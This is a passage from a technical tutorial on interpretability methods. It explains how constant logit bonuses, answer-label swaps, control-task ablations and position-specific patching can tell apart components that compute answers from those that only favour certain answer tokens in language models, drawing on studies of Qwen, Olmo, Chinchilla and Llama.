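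The bonus explained only part of the effect. For each prefix, Chen first fitted a single constant to the change in the gap between the two answers' scores, to represent a pure fixed preference. Chen then fitted a separate constant for each correct answer, to represent a fixed preference plus a task-dependent part. In Qwen3.6, the single constant correctly predicted whether a targeted answer would flip in 23% to 40% of cases, and the two constants did so in 65% to 79%. In Gemma 4 31B, the single constant was correct in 82% to 96% of cases.

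The better fit with two constants doesn't show that the prefixes affected the model's logic. How far a prefix moves an answer could also depend on the model's initial confidence, which can differ between the two groups of questions. The fit improved when Chen took the initial gap into account, but the predicted gaps for Qwen's targeted questions were still not much better than a simple average, and sometimes worse. So a bonus can match the number of flips without matching the effect on each question.

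*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison between a constant bonus and a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's internal state to change its answer. The bonus added or subtracted 3 from the logits of labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction", an amount chosen to match the vector's measured effect. When the researchers applied the bonus to every prompt, it caused 5,196 side effects in a Llama model. When they applied it only to the target tasks, it caused none and reached perfect accuracy on them, and the steering vector did the same under that restriction. The precision came from the rule about when to intervene. Similarly, a head that raises the logit for "A" only on multiple-choice prompts can look specific to the task even if it only adds a constant.

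The natural bonus for a component is its average contribution to each logit. For the component in the four-letter table, the analyst would set its output to zero, then add 2.2 to A's logit and 1.0 to each other letter's logit. If the ablation lowers restricted accuracy from 80% to 60% and the bonus raises it to 78%, the bonus has recovered 18 of the 20 lost points without using any information about the question. This can happen even on balanced data, because the component's preference may offset an opposite preference elsewhere in the model. The analyst should estimate the averages on one set of prompts and test the bonus on another, as Chen did with the fitted constants.

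The bonus gives the same logits as mean ablation over balanced prompts if only the component's direct effect matters and the scale of the residual stream stays fixed. The two can differ when later components respond to the component's output. A large difference means the component's constant output does more than shift the answer logits.

### Changing the answer symbols

Moving the correct answer from A to B changes both its letter and its position, so this swap can't distinguish a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the first option. Relabelling the options separates the two preferences because it changes the labels without changing the positions. The next table shows which logits five invented components raise when the second option is correct.

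| What the component raises | Options labelled A to D | Options labelled Q to T |
|---|---|---|
| The letter A | A | A |
| The first option's label | A | Q |
| Every option's label | A, B, C, D | Q, R, S, T |
| The familiar letter for the correct position | B | B |
| The correct option's label | B | R |

The component in the fourth row uses information about the question but affects only the logits of the old letters. On the new prompts, neither it nor the component that always raises A changes the logit differences among Q, R, S and T. The analyst should also record the logits of the old letters to tell the two components apart.

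In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Chinchilla's correct letter heads. They had found that three dimensions of each head's queries and keys, the vectors that determine where it attends, were enough to pick out the right label among A, B, C and D. Patching attention based on these three dimensions worked as well as patching the full attention.

They then relabelled the options with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, and kept the three dimensions they had derived from A to D. Patching recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The heads therefore seem to use both something general, such as an option's place in the list, and something tied to the usual letters. On the new prompts, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but less strongly. The researchers suggest that lists labelled A to D may have been far more common in the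 model's training data than lists with random letters.

The correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing when the answers were labelled 1 to 4. But Chinchilla did badly on these prompts, so the result is weak evidence of what the heads do when the model can answer. Switching to numbers also meant rewording the prompt and broadening the scoring rule, because the model spread its probability over forms such as "1" and "one". The researchers observed informally that the heads hardly attended to the numbers, although the information at those positions seemed intact.

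Before using new symbols, an analyst should therefore check that the model still answers well with them. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* compared models by their lowest accuracy across three sets of labels: A to D, the letters Q, Z, R and X, and 1 to 4. It also used a simple copying task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks what it is, to test whether each model could match answers to labels at all. Most of the models could do this with all three sets.

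The same study used new symbols to separate choosing an option from producing its label. In Olmo 7B Instruct, the researchers first patched the last position's state between prompts that differed only in where the correct option appeared. The model switched to the new letter from layer 24 onwards, and a single attention head in that layer accounted for the effect. When they patched from prompts whose options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the model switched decisively to the new letter only from layer 29.

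Olmo's late switch to the prompt's own labels also happens at that layer, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B switches at layer 23. Layer 29 was again decisive for Olmo when the researchers changed the labels from letters to numbers but kept the correct answer in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 carries the answer's position and layer 29 carries the token at that position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Mueller and colleagues, in which the model finds the answer's place in the list and then looks up the symbol there.

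If this is right, some components can help choose the answer without favouring any letter, while others only write the letter of the chosen option. Direct logit attribution would mostly find the components that write the letter. Their output still depends on which option the model has chosen, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as biased.

Using new symbols for the answers can't rule out a preference for what an answer means. For some of the experiments, Chen randomly assigned the letters A and B to the two possible judgements for each question. The prefixes still pushed Qwen3.6 towards a fixed meaning, "satisfiable" or "invalid", whichever letter stood for it, and the model gave the intended answer on at least 96% of the questions included. In tasks of this kind, the prompts need to balance the meanings as well as the letters.

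### Ablating the component on other tasks

If a component computes the answer to one kind of question, removing it should harm performance on other kinds less. The choice of control task matters because it can share the original task's answer tokens, its computation or both. The table shows the damage to expect from zero ablation, measured by full-vocabulary accuracy or the probability of the correct answer.

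| The component | Same kind of question, different answer tokens | Different kind of question, same answer tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Favours certain answer tokens | little damage | damage |
| Works out this kind of answer | damage | little damage |
| Does something the model always needs | damage | damage |

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, used control tasks to test claims about attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic, comparing quantities, properties of numbers, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a further control. Quirke set one head to zero at every token position and measured the fall in the log probability of the correct answer. A head's selectivity was the fall on its own task minus the largest fall on any other task.

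Removing head L23H12 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log probability of the correct answer on arithmetic by 0.26, a reduction of about 23% in the answer's probability. The largest drop in log probability on any other task was about 0.09, so by this measure the head was selective for arithmetic.

The result was different when Quirke counted wrong answers. Without L23H12, the model got 9.2% of 120 arithmetic prompts wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The figure for the worst-affected control was 10.0%, and most of those errors were on questions about clock times. Quirke concluded that the damage was not specific to arithmetic. Removing L23H12 also accounted for nearly all the damage caused by removing all five heads selected for the task, since removing only the other four caused none.

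The two results can both be right if Qwen's margins were smaller on clock times. In another of Quirke's experiments, Qwen ranked the correct answer first on 96.9% of arithmetic prompts but only 62.5% of clock-time prompts, so a small loss of log probability could have changed many answers about times. Comparing the fall in logit difference on the two tasks would avoid this problem. When wrong answers were counted, at least one set of heads did affect its own task most. Removing five heads selected for number properties in Llama 3 8B damaged 7.5% of answers on that task and at most 2.5% on any control.

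*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied the same reasoning to whole circuits. Across five models and six tasks, it compared the accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points.

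On most tasks, ablating a circuit of heads and MLP layers did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of each. Such a result shows that the circuit's components are important for the task, but a comparison with other tasks is needed to show that they are important for that task in particular.

The researchers also ablated the components that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks about as much as the components' own task. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Neuron circuits are weak in a different way, because they vary greatly from one example to the next. With the first search method, the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

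Tasks can share a component that doesn't favour certain answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers, which may do general work such as converting tokens into a usable form. The study also counted an answer as correct only if it was the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so components that only make the model answer in the right format could have contributed to the overlap, especially between the multiple-choice tasks. Measuring answer mass and restricted accuracy after each ablation would show how much they contributed.

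### Finding where the component acts

A component that only favours certain answers needs to act when the model is producing its answer. To find when a head matters, Quirke removed it at every position, then restored its original output at either the prompt tokens or the answer tokens. Restoring L23H12 at the answer tokens repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt tokens repaired only 2.2%. Quirke therefore calls it an "answer-side logit-bias head".

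When Quirke removed the five arithmetic heads, plausible wrong answers gained probability. This was a further reason for the label, since it suggested that the model hadn't simply broken down. But it doesn't show a bias either, because every other token gains probability if the correct answer's logit falls and nothing else changes.

The correct answer to an arithmetic question changes from prompt to prompt, so a head that always raised the same few numbers would not help much on average, unless those numbers were unusually common among the answers. L23H12 seems more likely to strengthen whichever answer the model already favours, as Lieberum and colleagues suspected of Chinchilla's amplification heads. Its effect on the logits would then depend on the task, even though the head did no arithmetic. Splitting its effect by correct answer, as in the swap test, would help to settle this.

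Acting late is therefore weak evidence of bias by itself. Chinchilla's correct letter heads also act where the model produces its answer. The evidence is stronger when a constant bonus also reproduces the effect. In the steering experiment on "entailment" and "contradiction", the model reasoned in words before it answered. The vector had its full effect when added only at the final label and no effect when added only during the reasoning. Since a constant bonus worked equally well, the vector almost certainly overrode the label without changing the reasoning.

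Acting early also doesn't prove that a component computes the answer. Quirke's example is head L0H0 in Qwen, which matters for questions about clock times. Restoring it over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired 6%. Quirke then moved the head's output from a prompt that asked the model to add a time into one that asked it to subtract. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have shifted the model towards the addition answer.

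The log probability of that answer rose by 1.21. But it rose by 1.34 when the output came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, so the head was not transferring the instruction to add. The log probabilities of several kinds of candidate answer rose together, including those of impossible answers. An analyst who measured only the expected answer's log probability would have mistaken this broad shift for a transfer of the operation.

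None of the eight heads and sets of heads that acted mainly on the prompt passed this transfer test. Quirke also used a same-answer control, in which the two prompts require different operations but have the same answer. If patching from such a prompt has a similar effect, the component may carry the answer rather than the operation.

The heads may still carry an instruction despite these failures. To check the method, Quirke added a known task vector to prompts that left the task unclear, and the success rate rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can evidently supply missing information, but it may be unable to override an instruction already in the prompt.

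Finding task information inside a component is even weaker evidence that the component computes the answer. Simple classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but they did as well or better with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

### What to report

A reader can judge most claims about a component's role if the analysis gives:

- the change in each candidate's logit, including the correct answer and its strongest rival
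- the change in logit difference for each correct answer separately
- the answer mass before and after the intervention
- the restricted accuracy before and after, also for each correct answer
- the exact intervention, including the source of any replacement output and the token positions changed
- the share of the effect that a constant bonus reproduces, with the size of the bonus and how the analyst chose it
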